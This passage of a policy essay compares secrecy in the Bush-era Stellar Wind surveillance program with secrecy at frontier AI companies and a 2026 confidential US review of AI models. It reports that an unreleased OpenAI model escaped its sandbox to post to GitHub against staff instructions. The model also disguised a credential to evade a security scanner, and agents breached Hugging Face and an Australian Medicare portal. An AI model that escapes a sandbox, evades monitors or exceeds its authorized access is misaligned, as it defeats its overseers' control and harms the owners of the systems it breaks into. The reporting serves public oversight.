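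The White House tried to bypass the three Justice Department lawyers. On March 9 Cheney told a meeting to which they were not invited that Bush might have to renew the program without the department's approval. Mueller replied that he could have a problem with that. Later that day Cheney warned Comey that he was risking thousands of lives. On March 10 White House officials briefed eight congressional leaders without anyone from the Justice Department present. According to Gonzales, the leaders agreed that the program should continue.

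That evening Bush sent Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first and advised Ashcroft not to sign. Ashcroft listed his objections from his bed, then pointed out that Comey was the acting attorney general. Card demanded that Comey come to the White House, and Comey insisted on bringing Theodore Olson, the solicitor general, as a witness. Comey understood that Cheney read Olson in to the program over the telephone, although getting Comey himself admitted had taken weeks of argument.

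Bush renewed the program on March 11 with a certification from Gonzales instead of the Justice Department. Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller considered resigning, and Mueller drafted a letter withdrawing the FBI from the program. When Comey met alone with Bush the next day, he got the impression that nobody had fully briefed the president on the department's concerns. Comey told him that the president's staff had known about them "for weeks". Mueller told Bush that he might resign, and Bush told him to work with Comey to fix the legal problems.

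Writing for the White House on March 16, Gonzales still maintained that the president had settled the interpretation of the law for the whole executive branch. But Bush modified the program on March 19 and again on April 2. Most details of the changes are redacted. On May 6 Goldsmith and Philbin completed a new opinion, which relied mainly on Congress's September 2001 resolution authorizing force against those responsible for the attacks. In July the bulk collection of email metadata became the first part of the program to move under a FISA court order, which limited who could search the data and why.

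### Why a few more lawyers changed the outcome

Philbin and Goldsmith objected because they checked Yoo's work against the statute and the facts, as a second lawyer normally does, not because they were hostile outsiders. The White House itself had picked Philbin, and Goldsmith advised Ashcroft to certify the program in December and again in January, while he was still reviewing it. Yoo's errors had survived for almost two years because nobody with the relevant training had both access to the program and the job of checking his work.

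Unlike Rockefeller, the new lawyers could also consult one another and ask for further help. Each lawyer's admission to the program made the next harder to refuse, because a lawyer who had found a problem could explain why his supervisor needed to know. By March 2004, Comey could discuss the program with Goldsmith, Philbin, Baker, his own chief of staff and a counselor to Ashcroft.

Bush probably changed course more because he risked losing the acting attorney general and the FBI director in an election year than because of the lawyers' legal objections. He had already renewed the program over those objections, and Comey had told the FBI to keep cooperating while the review continued. The two resignations would have led to questions that the White House could not easily answer without exposing the program. If Philbin alone had resigned, before the others knew the reasons, the White House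 could have handled it much more easily.

### After the New York Times disclosure

The New York Times revealed part of the program on December 16, 2005. Bush confirmed the next day that the NSA was intercepting international communications of people linked to al-Qaeda. In January 2006 the Justice Department published much of Goldsmith's legal reasoning, and officials briefed the rest of the FISA court.

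The collection of phone records stayed secret a little longer. USA Today reporters began asking about it early in 2006 and published their story on May 11. The government applied to the FISA court for an order covering the records on May 23 and received it the next day. According to the inspectors general, outside events were the main reason the government applied when it did.

Moving the interception of content under the FISA court's authority was harder. In January 2007 Judge Malcolm Howard allowed NSA officials to decide which foreign numbers and addresses met the legal standard, under the court's supervision. When the order came up for renewal that spring, Judge Roger Vinson ruled that FISA required the court to make those decisions. The NSA could then monitor only a fraction of the foreign targets it wanted. The government went to Congress, which passed a temporary law in August 2007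 and a longer-lasting one in 2008. Together the two laws gave the government broader surveillance powers than it had under Stellar Wind.

Disclosure gave judges and legislators a say in this kind of surveillance, and Congress chose to allow more of it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could also now impose penalties. In January 2009 the Justice Department admitted that the NSA had been checking phone records every day against a list of numbers, most of which had never met the required standard. In March the court barred the agency from searching the records without its permission in each case, except to protect against an imminent threat to life. Court supervision had not prevented the violation, which came to light more than two years after the court first authorized collection of the records.

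### The reasons for tight access, and its costs

Hayden defended the program, saying FISA was too slow when many people expected another attack at any moment. That was a reason to bypass the court, but it did not explain why the White House kept out Bybee and Thompson. The administration kept the program secret mainly to protect its methods. After the disclosure, officials called the program's undisclosed operational details "very, very important" to national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information*. A terrorist who knew which communications the NSA could reach would have good reason to avoid them. Hayden also thought it would have been inappropriate to bring in the NSA's inspector general before operations had settled down and while nobody knew how long the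 program would last.

These reasons justified keeping the program secret from the public, and perhaps from most of Congress. They were much weaker reasons for keeping it from senior Justice Department lawyers. Operational staff at three agencies already knew about the program, so having one more lawyer check Yoo's opinions would have added little risk.

The Justice Department's inspector general found it "extraordinary and inappropriate" that the department had relied on a single lawyer for the first legal assessment. The lack of review contributed to an analysis that was, at a minimum, factually flawed, and the White House's restrictions kept the department from giving Bush the best available advice. The inspector general could not establish how hard Ashcroft had pressed for more help before 2003, because Ashcroft refused an interview. No prosecutor in the department had access to the program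 until mid-2004, so the lawyers best placed to judge what the government had to disclose to defendants in terrorism cases could not advise on it. The inspector general recommended that the department consider whether it had to re-examine past cases for evidence it should have disclosed.

Secrecy also made the intelligence harder to use. The FBI sent its field offices phone numbers to investigate but hid where the numbers came from and barred agents from using them in court. Some agents complained that the leads included too little information about the suspected terrorists, and managers could not rank the leads as they saw fit. But none of the field agents interviewed could name an investigation that the ban on court use had harmed. In a story that Statewatch reposted as *Declassified report shows doubts about value of N.S.A.'s warrantless spying*, The New York Times concluded that secrecy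 had made the program less effective.

The program's value is harder to judge. An FBI study of a sample of leads from 2001 to 2005 found that 1.2 percent contributed significantly to identifying a terrorist, deporting a suspect or recruiting an informant. A second study, of leads from August 2004 on, found none that did. Tracing a suspect's contacts will always turn up many innocent people, so secrecy cannot fully explain these results. Mueller considered the program useful and would not judge it by the percentage of leads that proved valuable. Hayden told the Senate that it would almost certainly have located two of the September 11 hijackers. The CIA had no system for tracking whether the program's reports helped, so even its supporters had little evidence that it worked.

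### The three counts for Stellar Wind

Operational staff at the NSA, the FBI and the CIA knew the program existed, as did a few White House officials. By early 2003, the only others who knew were three Justice Department officials, the NSA's lawyers and inspector general, a few members of Congress and the presiding judge of the FISA court.

Perhaps nobody understood the whole program in its first two years. Hayden knew the operations best, but he had missed what the first authorization allowed. Yoo knew the legal theory, but his opinions did not accurately describe the collection. Addington knew the authorizations because he had drafted the first of them. He declined or ignored the inspectors general's request for an interview, so it is unclear how much he knew about the NSA's daily work. The lawyers who compared the opinions with the collection in March 2004 were the first people known to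 have done so.

Bush could have ended the program at any time by not signing the next renewal. Ashcroft could have withheld his certification, though Bush showed in March 2004 that he was willing to proceed without it. Comey and Mueller could not order a change, but they got one by threatening to resign. Kollar-Kotelly could keep the program's information out of her court but had no power over the program itself until the government began asking for her orders in July 2004. Rockefeller could do little more than write a letter and keep a copy.

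## Secrecy inside frontier AI companies

While OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in the company's shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI itself decided whom to clear, and it used much the same methods of compartmentalization and reading in that the Pentagon uses for special access programs. The law protects a company's secrets less strongly than a government's, but it also gives fewer outsiders a right to hear them. No federal statute entitles a group of legislators to be briefed on a company's new AI model the way the Gang of Eight is briefed on covert actions.

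### What developers can conceal

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its *weights* are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Many leading developers keep their weights and training methods secret. They can also withhold what a model can do, what instructions they have given it and how their own staff use it.

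Fear of theft is a good reason to hide weights and methods. A foreign government or criminal group that copied a model could run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. OpenAI lists insider threats among the risks it guards against in its security plans for partnerships with foreign governments. Fear of theft is a weaker reason to hide what a model can do. Disclosing that might show a rival which line of research works, as the Pentagon feared when it argued for hiding budget totals, but the rival would still have to do the research.

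The public often has much more to gain than a thief does from knowing what instructions a developer gives its models and how it uses them internally. A *system prompt* is text that the developer places before each user's request to set the model's role. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites press reports that the system prompt for Grok 3, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. Users who had not seen the instruction could not have known why such sources were missing from an answer.

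Internal use can be just as hard to judge from outside. Developers do some of their research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Someone who tests only the public version, which refuses many harmful requests, will underestimate what the company's staff can do. Outsiders need to know that such a model exists, who may use it and for what. A developer could disclose all of this without exposing the weights.

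### Access by project at OpenAI

The best-documented internal restrictions are OpenAI's, described in a July 2025 Financial Times report that relied on unnamed people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the company called its system "tenting" and limited information about a project to team members who were read in to it. Some areas required fingerprint scans. OpenAI also kept part of its computing infrastructure physically separate from outside networks and blocked other internal systems from connecting to the internet without approval.

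The restrictions applied to senior staff too, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said OpenAI later began reading people in to the particular things they needed. Groves had a similar rule on the Manhattan Project, where people also complained that it slowed the work.

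OpenAI had been improving its security since 2024 and sped up that work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Tenting does little to prevent that, because any customer can collect a public model's outputs. It protects better against spies and careless employees, who could give away much more.

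None of these accounts says how many people OpenAI read in to a project or whether it kept out anyone checking a model's safety. An excluded safety researcher would face the same problem the Pentagon's cost analysts faced on the A-12.

### The argument about internal deployment

Stix and most of her colleagues worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. They were concerned with *internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model inside its own organization, before or without public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a model that generates speech, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024, partly to do safety research. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company already had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

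Stix and colleagues expect these periods to get longer, and some models never to be released. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, its developer may earn more by using it to build better models than by selling access. Selling access would also let competitors use the model. One company, Safe Superintelligence, has said that its first product will be a superintelligent system, which implies that it will keep everything it builds before then to itself.

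Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible speedup with a simple calculation. Suppose that better methods currently cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that a new internal model raises this yearly factor to nine. The company then achieves a threefold gain in half a year, since 9^(1/2) = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but a year's worth of progress takes half as long, so in that sense the speed only doubles. They chose the factor of nine for illustration, and no measurement supports it.

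Outsiders might not notice such a speedup. They now judge progress mostly by testing released models and tracking purchases of computer chips, but the company in this scenario improves its software on machines it already owns. A small group could then gain power without outsiders knowing. Corporate misconduct usually requires many employees to cooperate, and some of them object or leave records. An executive with a few trusted researchers and a sufficiently capable AI system might not need the other employees' cooperation.

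The argument therefore has three main premises: developers will have reason to keep their best models to themselves, outsiders will not be able to tell, and AI will replace the people who might otherwise refuse to help. The examples from 2022 to 2024 support only the first premise, and only weakly, because the companies eventually released comparable products. Competition also counts against that premise. A company that needs customers and investors has reason to show off its best work, and if several developers improve at a similar pace, none can get far ahead in secret.

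The second premise is plausible for a model that stays on the developer's own computers, but models that use the internet leave traces. The third depends on AI systems far more reliable than those of 2025, and it ignores the possibility that monitoring software or a suspicious colleague would catch the group. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they had very little public information about how companies use models internally. This makes their claim of a gap in public knowledge convincing, but it also means they could not show that anyone was exploiting it.

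Their own proposals would limit access to powerful internal models to people who need it, perhaps with security clearances. They also warn that restricting access to a few leaders reduces accountability, so they propose that an internal board oversee deployment and that companies report to selected government agencies before using a powerful model themselves.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

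In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks that by default the system's existence will be a closely guarded secret for some months.

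Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because they would fear public anger, faster competition and being shut down. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was *aligned*, meaning that it had the goals and limits its developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thought this group would most likely end up trusting a misaligned system. If the system was aligned, the same people would have enough power to be tempted to abuse it.

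He also explains why a company might tell the president. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had known about it for months would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. If he is right, telling one powerful official could make a program harder to challenge, especially if that official lacked the technical knowledge to judge it and avoided consulting experts for fear of leaks.

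Kokotajlo's estimate of the delay fits GPT-4, although Voice Engine took longer. His prediction that AGI is near is much less certain, and he allows that AGI could be hard to hide if training it meant learning from millions of customers. The claim that a small group will judge badly also needs qualifying. Kokotajlo mentions the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations in secret and correctly concluded that it would not. He replies that an AGI project would rely less on calculation and more on speculation, which seems fair, since nobody has equations that predict what goals a trained model will have.

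In the surveillance program, a few newly admitted lawyers found the flaws in John Yoo's opinions, which suggests that reviewers' independence may matter more than their number. A few dozen researchers might be adequate reviewers if some of them had no stake in the launch and could reach someone able to stop it. In his scenario, Kokotajlo assumes that the people in charge would discount what such researchers told them.

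He used to believe that openness was dangerous because it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can anyway, and the Chinese government to find out regardless. He compares this to the atomic bomb, which its managers hid from nearly all of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. His argument is weaker for other American companies, which probably have worse spies than the Chinese government and might learn more from an announcement.

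Kokotajlo proposes that companies report their best internal test scores once models reach a set level, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models their staff are using. Companies would also publish their reasons for thinking the models safe and let employees criticize those reasons without prior approval. He does not want developers to publish their weights. He says he is surer of the argument than of any of these measures.

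### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The model could work by itself for very long periods, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes problems this caused. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the task's own instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted to GitHub. In another case it split a login credential into two disguised pieces so that a security scanner would not recognize it.

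OpenAI paused internal use of the model, developed new tests, built a monitor that could interrupt long sessions, and then restored limited access. Outsiders had known since May that the model existed and was good at mathematics. They did not know why OpenAI had paused it, and they could not comment on the decision to resume until OpenAI published its account several weeks after restoring access.

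The episode also counts in the company's favor, because a small, monitored group of users found the problem and the company acted on it. OpenAI does not say how many people had access, who ordered the pause or who ended it. The model was not wholly hidden, since other people working on the same public task saw its GitHub post before OpenAI took it down, and several used the method in their own entries. They could see the code but had no obvious way of knowing that the model had broken out of a sandbox to share it.

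That July, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test also got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach the same month. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI said the activity came mainly from a research model that it never intended to release. Oversight that began at product launch would have missed that model. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". He asked 16 questions and demanded records of how the company handled such behavior. Hawley could investigate only after the test was over and OpenAI had decided what to publish.

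OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable. In August the company announced preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the highest cybersecurity risk level in its safety rules. This public warning was unusually early, but outsiders had to rely on the company's own assessment.

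### The Medicare portal breach

The most detailed dates come from an incident in Australia. Early on June 19, 2026, local time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

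OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. For most of the eight weeks before that, the company probably did not know what its agent had done, so it had nothing to conceal. After August 12, it waited another 29 days before telling anyone in the Australian government. On September 10 it emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there did not see the message until the next afternoon, and they confirmed the weakness in the portal on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials found out nine days after the email.

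Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Asked why the company had not gone to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

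His explanation is plausible and consistent with the published timeline, but it accounts better for the choice of inbox than for the 29 days. The timeline does not show who at OpenAI decided when to write, or whether senior executives knew in August. According to the timeline, Services Australia could not fix a hole in its own system while only OpenAI knew about it. Kwon said the company had since begun monitoring models in real time during training, and that it had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

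### How much comes out anyway

Companies also publish a good deal about their models. Developers often release a frontier model with a *system card*, a document that describes its abilities, safety tests and remaining risks. Stix and colleagues accept that the public generally learns about a released model's capabilities at launch or soon after. They want companies to write a system card before internal use begins, because one issued at release comes too late to inform anyone about the months of internal use before it.

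Voluntary incident reports can reveal more. In July, OpenAI voluntarily described how its model had disguised a credential, which gave other developers a specific fault to look for. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of government websites and found none. But a company that reports voluntarily also chooses what to leave out and when to publish, and an outsider could not repeat Anthropic's search without the transcripts. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure of incidents.

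Former employees can speak with some authority. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, publicly accused the company in March 2025 of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. He argued that a new OpenAI statement favored releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. Kokotajlo's essay is another example. Both men drew on inside experience, but they wrote about general policy and predictions, which former employees can discuss without revealing a hidden project.

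In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter was public, so it didn't depend on a superior to deliver it, unlike Leo Szilard's 1945 petition, which never got past Stimson's office. The number of signatures does not show how many signers knew about any particular unreleased model, and signing did not give them the power to stop one.

### Contracts and criminal law

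This freedom to speak is the clearest difference between company secrecy and government secrecy. Someone who leaks classified information can go to prison, while an employee who reveals an AI company's plans mainly risks dismissal and a lawsuit. Those risks are serious, but they leave employees more room to resign, criticize and sign letters.

Company secrecy differs from government classification in degree, since stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime in the United States. An employee who copied a model's weights could face prosecution. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect someone who believes a project is dangerous but legal.

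In another respect, companies are freer than governments to keep secrets. Obama's executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide errors or prevent embarrassment. A company can withhold a test result for those reasons unless a law or contract requires it to disclose the result. But it cannot refuse a congressional demand for documents on the grounds that a senator lacks a security clearance.

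### The three counts, and what is unknown

How many people know that a model exists depends on the model. Anyone who followed the news in May 2026 could have known that OpenAI's long-horizon model existed. Nobody has published a list of the people read in to o1, or the number who could use the long-horizon model before its pause. The number of models that companies have never mentioned is also unknown.

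It is also not known who understood any of these projects as a whole. A team that studies severe risks across a company's models might come closest, but the status of OpenAI's team is disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it. Even a complete team would have had trouble following what the agents did, since the company found the Medicare breach only by reviewing old runs.

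OpenAI paused internal use of the long-horizon model but has not said who made that decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they let OpenAI restructure. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. The rule applies only once a question reaches the directors, and no public account shows whether the pause, its end or the August record of the Medicare breach ever reached them.

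## The US government's confidential review of AI models in 2026

On August 4, 2026, White House staff met representatives of several large technology companies to go over the rules for a new government review of advanced AI models. The White House did not plan to show the rules to anyone outside the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), which cited three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Outsiders already knew little about the models that companies had not released, and now they also did not know how the government would examine those models.

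### How the review moved toward the security agencies

A small Commerce Department office, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests frontier models. On May 5, 2026, the department announced testing agreements with AI developers, and within a week it removed the announcement from its website. In June, the press reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The center did stop, and in August Congress began asking why, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

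Meanwhile the White House was reacting to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, such models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, changed the thinking of an administration that had consistently resisted AI rules. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the White House invited top AI executives to watch President Donald Trump sign an order, then abruptly postponed the signing.

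On June 2, Trump signed an order nearly identical to the draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes two notable differences. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it more widely. The signed order allowed 30, though some industry officials wanted 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the agencies had to consult.

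The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to complete two tasks. One was a classified set of tests to measure how capable AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary process for developers, with three steps:

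1. A developer asks whether a model it is building is covered, and the director of the NSA decides.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

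The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the government may have it for much longer than that before the public can use it. The order creates no licensing requirement and no right that a court could enforce.

In Pozen's terms, the review was a shallow secret from the start. The order made public that a review would exist, who would run it and which part would be classified. Journalists, senators and a nonprofit group could therefore ask for the rest, which outsiders could not do with Stellar Wind during its first four years.

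### Who got to read the framework

The 60 days ended on August 1. A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. A larger group reviewed the text at the August 4 meeting. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies the government selected would know the details.

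Some of the framework's contents leaked immediately. Several unnamed people briefed on the meetings told Axios that it covered only models that were closed-source, had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks, but that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The closed-source requirement excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download, even though an open model could turn out to be just as good at hacking.

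Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement and that smaller labs were unhappy. Much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds were set or who the trusted partners were. A small developer could ask the government whether its model was covered, but it would have to do so without having read the terms, which three of its largest competitors had helped to revise.

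### The lawsuit and the 30 records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, filed requests under the act on August 7. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked for an index giving the legal and factual grounds for anything the agencies withheld.

On September 1, Protect Democracy sued the Office of the National Cyber Director (a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy), the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the review, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In a proposed order, it asked the court to make the agencies hand over their records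 by September 30 (Protect Democracy, 2026). Its supporters in court included people the White House had left out of the process, including a startup investor, a California state senator and the editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30 the cyber director's office, answering for all four defendants, refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite the September agreement. The government's letter and index cover 30 records totaling 60 pages, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out:

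| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 (internal advice) |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a covered model before release, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute), 4 (business secrets) |

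Only Exemption 1 concerns classified information. It applies when officials have properly classified a record under an executive order such as Obama's. The letter says disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That wording falls between the order's definitions of Secret ("serious damage") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"), which leaves the classification level unclear.

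The claim is also hard to reconcile with The Next Web's report in early August that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. That report may have been wrong, or officials may have classified the framework afterwards. Obama's order allows them to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's direction. It is also possible that only a few passages are classified. Agencies must normally release whatever they can separate from the protected parts, but the government says it cannot separate anything in these 60 pages.

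The other exemptions would protect the records even if none of them were classified. For Exemption 3, the government relies on a 2015 law protecting cybersecurity information that companies share with officials. That law fits messages about a company's partners better than it fits rules the government wrote itself. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and the government argues that it identified the trusted partners from customer lists that the companies had submitted in confidence. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the names, and a thief could also use the list to learn where to look for a powerful hacking tool.

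Exemption 5 protects the president's communications, officials' deliberations and lawyers' advice. The government claims only this exemption for the May draft, so it is not withholding the draft as classified. It cites the draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework, and the draft includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, where Yoo wrote his surveillance opinions. Keeping legal advice private is routine, and a voluntary program needs much less legal justification than one that bypasses a surveillance statute, but nobody outside the executive branch can check the reasoning in the draft.

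The part of Exemption 5 that protects deliberations looks like a weak basis for withholding the framework itself. Courts generally protect deliberations before a decision, not the policy an agency then adopts, and a White House official had called the framework complete. The protection for presidential communications is broader and might still apply. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

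The refusal still revealed that officials sent the first message about trusted partners on June 25, five weeks before they finished the framework, so they were already clearing customers for early access while still writing the rules. This partly supports Allen's complaint that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get them. The index shows officials clearing the early customers but not blocking a release. The order gives them no power to block one, though a company might hesitate to defy an agency that regulates it or buys from it.

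### A new task force and a weaker testing center

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other three leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of the four runs the Commerce Department or its testing center. The force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff.

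*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force had adopted its charter by October 15. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force then told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Incident reports could give the government earlier warning of breaches like the one at Medicare in Australia, but the public would see them only if the force or the companies published them.

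CAISI, by contrast, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) but has no permanent head. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is also its acting director. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

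On November 8 the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently become the center's informal supervisor, at least in part. The claim rests on two former government officials, who said CAISSI staff had been asked to report to the office. The AP says both had knowledge of the continuing discussions. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

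Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, which it lacks. Publishing test results would help settle the argument, because outsiders could compare the center's findings with their own. As long as the center publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether a finding has changed between the laboratory and the White House.

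Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director and one of the officials most closely associated with the June order, lost his job after the November elections. He had carried out the order and at times clashed with officials and technology executives over how to increase oversight of leading models. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, cited an unnamed person who said Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the work. His successor, Kirsten Davies, came from the Defense Department.

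### Who gained influence and who lost it

Security officials gained the most. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, the intelligence director leads the new task force, and a former Pentagon official now runs the office that holds the customer lists. The order requires the agencies to consult Commerce about designing the tests and the framework, but the NSA director does not have to consult Commerce before deciding that a model is covered. CAISSI's staff may still do useful tests and influence decisions in private, but they can no longer publish warnings, which they could once do even if no one at the White House agreed.

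The invited companies gave up some privacy and gained a say in the rules. They can also decline to take part. Uninvited companies have no say, and those that want to use a new model for defense may not know how to become a trusted partner. The framework apparently does not apply to developers of open models, so they avoid the review but have no part in shaping a system that may later expand.

Congress has had partial access. In April, before the order existed, companies gave classified briefings to House committee staff. This was an improvement on Gang of Eight briefings, to which members often could not bring staff. But the companies chose what to present, and the briefings came months before officials finished the framework, so they could not have covered its final terms. On May 13, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to Cairncross about models that could find and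 exploit software flaws faster than existing institutions could handle, and they already understood the danger well enough to propose specific remedies.

Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported that in early October two Democratic senators wrote to administration officials to ask how much the industry had influenced the framework itself. Individual senators can embarrass an administration but cannot compel it to answer, so the two had less legal power to get a response than Protect Democracy, which could ask a judge to enforce its request.

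That will change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act give officials no authority to withhold records from Congress. The executive branch applies that rule to committees but not to individual members, so it matters who chairs them. The president could still claim executive privilege, and he might rely on presidential communications, as the October letter did. Democrats have already complained that the administration was slow to explain recent computer outages, which companies and agencies suffered after patching flaws found by AI.

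Outside researchers lost a source of independent evidence. The June order allows the agencies to share assessments with researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to officials. On December 3 the administration's task force met the six signatories of the White House accord, a voluntary safety pact. Afterwards the White House repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That view may well be right, but researchers had no CAISSI report to check it against.

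### The case for confidentiality

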